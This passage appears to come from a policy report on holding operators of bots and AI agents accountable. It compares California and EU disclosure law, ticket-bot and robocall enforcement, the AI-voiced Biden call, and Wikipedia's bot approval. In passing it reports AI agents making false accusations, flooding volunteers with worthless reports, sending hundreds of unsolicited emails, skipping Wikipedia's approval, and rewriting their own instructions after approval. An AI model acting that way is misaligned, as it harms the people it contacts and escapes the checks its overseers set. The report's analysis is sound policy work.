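EFF objected that requiring harmless bots to identify themselves would violate the First Amendment. The committee thought this debatable, citing a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that constitutional protection may weaken when software makes decisions that no human has made. On that reasoning, an unsupervised agent's posts might have little protection, but would have more if the operator had given it detailed instructions to express the operator's own opinions.

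The Assembly passed AB 410 77 to 2, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025), and Microsoft supported it. The bill set a penalty of $1,000 per violation, which only public lawyers could seek. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 410* (2025) estimated that a day in court costs about $10,500 in staff time, more than the penalty for ten violations. That committee held the bill on 29 August 2025, and LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) records no action since. In May 2026 the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* still had its 2018 wording.

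California has since concentrated on companies that are easy to find. National Law Review's *When AI Feels Human* (2026) notes that the state's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, lets private citizens sue. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) lists another new law, AB 1609, which requires businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot. Neither law applies to a hobbyist whose agent submits code.

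### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union puts most of the duty to disclose on the provider of the AI system. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) contrasted this with California's focus on individuals, and pointed out that regulators could enforce the European rule without unmasking the person using the bot. The final Act kept this approach. Under Article 50, providers must design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images or sound must also mark the output in a way that software can detect.

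Professional users have a narrower duty to disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The duty to label text doesn't apply if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. A company whose agent writes about public affairs can either review the posts and take responsibility for them or label them. Labelling takes much less work, so the exception gives companies little incentive to supervise their agents.

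Hobbyists don't even have that incentive, because the Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes personal, non-professional use. Article 50 does apply to providers of free and open-source systems, but if the disclosure depends on a line in a text file, as an OpenClaw agent's personality does, the user can delete that line.

Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after the European Commission adopted its guidelines on 20 July. By then the EU had postponed most of its rules on high-risk AI but left the Article 50 duties largely intact, as Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* explains. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the law that made the changes. The only delay to Article 50 concerned the marking of output by generative systems already on the market, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.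 That delay ended on 2 December 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, so all of Article 50 now applies.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. National regulators have had this power for only four months, which is too short to tell whether companies will change how they run their agents.

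Even perfect compliance with disclosure laws would do little to prevent most of the harm that careless agents cause. A label helps people who might otherwise mistake a bot for a person and trust it, and it helps projects that want to reject AI contributions. But a labeled bot can still make a false accusation or take up an hour of a volunteer's time with a worthless report.

### Ticket bots

The US Better Online Ticket Sales Act, or BOTS Act, bans people from getting around the technical controls that a ticket seller uses to limit purchases or keep the queue fair, but it does not ban bots as such. It also bans reselling tickets obtained this way if the reseller took part in getting around the controls, or knew or should have known about it, so it covers careless resellers as well as dishonest ones. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can enforce the law, but fans who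 miss out on tickets can't sue under it.

The FTC brought its first cases under the law in January 2021, more than four years after Congress passed it. The Justice Department, acting jointly with the FTC, announced settlements with three New York ticket brokers. According to the FTC, the brokers had used automated software to buy tens of thousands of tickets and made millions of dollars reselling them. The judgments totaled more than $31 million, but the brokers couldn't pay, so the FTC suspended all but $3.7 million.

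The brokers would owe the rest if they broke the law again, had lied about their finances or failed to provide regular records, as Gizmodo's *FTC Fines Ticket Brokers $3.7 Million* explains. This makes a second offence much riskier for a broker who has hidden money or later becomes rich, but changes little for one who is judgment-proof, as the spammer Sanford Wallace was.

The commission brought no further cases until 2025, when President Trump ordered it to enforce the law rigorously. That August it sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, over nearly 380,000 tickets bought from Ticketmaster in about 14 months. According to the complaint, the company used thousands of accounts, many fictitious or borrowed, along with proxy connections and equipment for receiving verification codes on many phone numbers. The company had already sued the commission, arguing that it hadn't used bots and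 so the Act didn't apply.

In September 2025 the commission and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation. They alleged that Ticketmaster knew brokers were evading its purchase limits and tolerated this because it also earned fees when the brokers resold the tickets. Live Nation disputes the allegations. If they are true, Ticketmaster was profiting from the brokers it was best placed to stop. A code host that sells AI tools could have a similar conflict of interest over agents, though it could also lose developers if its site fills with slop.

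In July 2026 Elite Events and Tickets, a Georgia broker, agreed to pay $300,000 over its resale of tickets. *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica* (Sicurella, 2026) puts their value at millions of dollars. The company allegedly hid behind many intermediaries and proxies, according to Law360's *Ticket Broker Pays $300K To Settle Concert Resale Claims*. In October the FTC sued another broker, REPS & Company, accusing it of exceeding purchase limits to buy millions of tickets (Newsroom America, *FTC Sues Ticket Broker REPS & Company Over Illegal Ticket-Buying Tactics*, 2026).

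The alleged purchases have grown from tens of thousands of tickets in the 2021 cases to millions in 2026. This doesn't prove that ticket bots have become more common, because the cases cover different periods and the commission may have chosen bigger targets. But the figures don't suggest that the first settlements deterred other brokers either. The next cases came four years after the first, so a broker had little reason to expect to be caught.

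### Robocalls

US robocall law, unlike defamation law, offers victims a fixed sum for each violation. Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, someone who receives an illegal automated call can sue for $500 without proving a financial loss, and a court can raise this to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. Lawyers can combine thousands of these small claims into one class action, so a case may be worth bringing even if no single victim would sue alone.

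A similar law for agents would cover harms too small for an ordinary lawsuit. At $500 each, the roughly 300 emails that AI Village's agents sent to charities and journalists would have cost the project up to $150,000. Any operator would notice a penalty that large, but it seems harsh for emails that most people could delete in seconds.

The main complaint about these lawsuits is that they target companies that are easy to find and rarely reach fraudsters, such as someone selling fake insurance from abroad with a false caller ID. Ajit Pai, then a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), wrote in 2015 that cases had risen from 14 in 2008 to 1,908 in the first nine months of 2014. One of his examples was a class action against the Los Angeles Lakers basketball team. Fans had sent text messages to appear on the arena's screen, and the team had texted back to confirm receipt.

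However, a company that is easy to find may still deserve to be sued. In 2017 a jury found the satellite television company Dish Network responsible for more than 51,000 illegal calls by a dealer that sold its services. The jury awarded $400 per call, and the judge tripled the award to about $61 million because Dish had ignored repeated signs of what the dealer was doing. In a separate government case, Dish agreed in 2020 to pay $210 million. Although the dealer was run by people, Dish's fault resembles that of an operator who starts an AI agent and then ignores complaints about it.

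The government has had far less success collecting fines from smaller callers. Since 2015 the FCC had imposed $208.4 million in penalties under the robocall law and collected $6,790, or about $33 of every million, according to figures that the Wall Street Journal obtained through a freedom of information request in 2019 and that Fox News cited in *The FCC has fined robocallers $208 million*. IAPP's *FCC and FTC admit challenges to collecting penalties* reports that the Federal Trade Commission had collected $121 million of the $1.5 billion that courts had awarded since 2004, about 8%.

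One reason is that the FCC can't enforce its own fines. It has to pass unpaid ones to the Justice Department, which decides whether to go to court. Another is that many of the callers are individuals or small operations, according to a spokesman quoted by Harton (2019). Regulators sometimes accept what a caller can pay. Consumer Reports' *Rogues' Gallery of Robocallers* lists one who owed $2.2 million under a 2017 judgment but had to pay only $65,000.

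Fines have since become larger. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Imposes Record $225 Million Fine for Spoofed Health Insurance Robocalls* (2021) describes what was then the FCC's largest robocall fine and the wider powers Congress had given the agency in the 2019 TRACED Act. But the total number of robocalls has not clearly fallen. YouMail, a robocall-blocking company, estimated that Americans received about 48 billion in 2018, 59 billion in 2019 and 53 billion in 2024. Many were legal, such as pharmacy reminders.

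Pressure on phone carriers had a more visible effect. Aaron Michael Jones, also in Consumer Reports' gallery, was under a lifetime ban on telemarketing when he helped run an operation that made more than 5 billion calls about car warranties in three months of 2021. In July 2022 the FCC directed carriers to stop carrying the operation's calls, and the agency later reported that warranty robocalls had fallen by 99%. A year later, when most of the calls had already stopped, it fined the operation nearly $300 million. The lifetime ban had failed because Jones could still buy phone service, whereas carriers could block his calls whether or not he feared a fine.

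### The fake Biden call

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. The calls came from Steve Kramer, a political consultant, who had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. Kramer said he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. Like MJ Rathbun's operator, he presented the episode as a kind of experiment, but he was not careless, because he had chosen the message himself.

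It took investigators about two weeks to identify the companies that had carried the calls. Each phone carrier knows which company handed it a call, so investigators can work backwards from the recipient, even if the caller ID is false. No comparable chain exists for an agent's posts. Within weeks, the FCC announced that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the 1991 law, so callers need consent to use them.

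| Who | Proceeding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Kramer | FCC, for a false caller ID | $6 million fine, September 2024 |
| Steve Kramer | New Hampshire prosecution for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate | Acquitted, June 2025 |
| Lingo Telecom, the phone carrier | FCC, for failing to verify the caller ID | $1 million settlement, August 2024 |

Kramer's defence argued that Biden was not on the ballot and that the primary was not a real election because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognise it. The jury didn't have to explain its verdict, but the case shows that a law written for one kind of wrong can apply poorly to a new one, even when it is clear who was responsible.

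Lingo had marked the calls with the highest level of trust in the caller ID, although the number belonged to someone else. It had not written or recorded the message. It agreed to pay and to check its customers more carefully. Those checks could prevent harm by callers whom a fine would not deter. A model provider held responsible for the customers it accepts would have a similar reason to check them.

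### How Wikipedia approves a bot

On the English-language Wikipedia, the approval process has five steps:

1. The operator creates a separate account for the bot, with a page that names the operator's own account.
2. The operator files a public request that describes the task, how fast the bot will edit and whether a person will check its work.
3. Other editors ask questions. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, made up of volunteers who know bots well, can then authorise a short trial, often of about 50 edits.
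4. The operator reports the results, and the group approves the task, rejects it or asks for another trial.
5. An approved bot receives a "flag" that keeps its routine edits out of the lists volunteers use to watch for problems.

Approval covers only the task in the request. The operator must answer questions about the bot and stop it if it malfunctions, and many bots have a button that lets others stop them. Administrators can block a bot without waiting for its operator. The operator is usually known only by a username, but editors with a good record are more likely to be approved, and they would have something to lose if they abused the approval.

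The English Wikipedia has approved more than 2,000 tasks in this way. Most are narrow, such as correcting links or adding dates to maintenance notices. A trial of 50 edits is a useful test of a simple script because the next 50,000 edits follow the same rules. Reviewers can often read the code too. A faulty script tends to repeat the same mistake, so people notice it and can undo all the edits together.

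Approved bots do sometimes conflict with each other. Milena Tsvetkova and co-authors (2017) found that bots on the English Wikipedia had undone other bots' edits an average of 105 times each over ten years, compared with 3 times for humans undoing other humans. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker examined these cases later that year and concluded that very few were real conflicts. Often one bot was updating a link that another had set correctly before someone moved the page. This supports the view that the approval process works, though no study has compared Wikipedia with a similar site without one.

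A short trial is much less informative about an AI agent. If an agent did something harmful in a random 2% of its edits, it would have a 36% chance of completing 50 edits without a problem. The agent could also change after approval, because it can rewrite its instructions and the model provider can replace the model. A bot can use machine learning and still be approved. In 2010, Wikipedia approved ClueBot NG, which uses machine learning to detect vandalism. But ClueBot NG mainly undoes edits, which a person can easily restore, while an agent that writes prose can make a different mistake in every article.

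The March 2026 rule against AI-written text eliminated most of the tasks for which an operator could have sought approval for such an agent. Previously, an operator could have applied to let an agent expand existing articles, and volunteers could have tested it. The Bot Approvals Group can no longer approve that task, even if the trial goes well and the operator is responsive. It could presumably still approve an agent that only looked for broken links or reported suspicious edits.

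The rule also covers human contributors, so an editor can remove AI-written text without establishing whether the account belongs to an agent or a human. But the editor still has to recognise the text as AI-written, and may get this wrong. Under the approval requirement, by contrast, an undeclared bot is breaking the rules even if its edits are good.

### Access and traceability

These rules seem to work better when operators want continued access or can be traced. Wikipedia's bot operators answer questions because they want their bots to keep running. Dish and Lingo paid because they had addresses, assets and customers. The FCC's fines went largely unpaid when the callers were individuals who could disappear or had little money. California's bot law doesn't make anyone responsible for finding an anonymous operator.

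The ticket brokers are strong evidence against this explanation. They are registered companies that need access to Ticketmaster every day, yet according to the commission, they responded by creating or buying thousands of accounts. Companies that strongly need access can therefore still evade a rule when accounts are cheap and breaking the rule is profitable. Tracing the person responsible isn't enough either, since prosecutors knew exactly who Kramer was and still lost.

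Wikipedia's success may also be due more to who applies than to the approval process. People willing to describe their plans in public and answer strangers' questions were probably careful already. The operator of TomWikiAssist, the agent that Wikipedia blocked, skipped the process. Voluntary registration for agents has the same weakness.

People also gain more from breaking some of these rules than others, which may matter as much as access or traceability. A ticket broker can make millions by evading a purchase limit, while a hobbyist who ignores Wikipedia's process saves a few hours of paperwork and supervision. An approval rule could therefore work on hobbyists even though a prohibition failed to stop brokers. But as with registration, the platform would have to enforce the rule before an agent starts posting, and recognise agents that use ordinary accounts and edit at a human pace.
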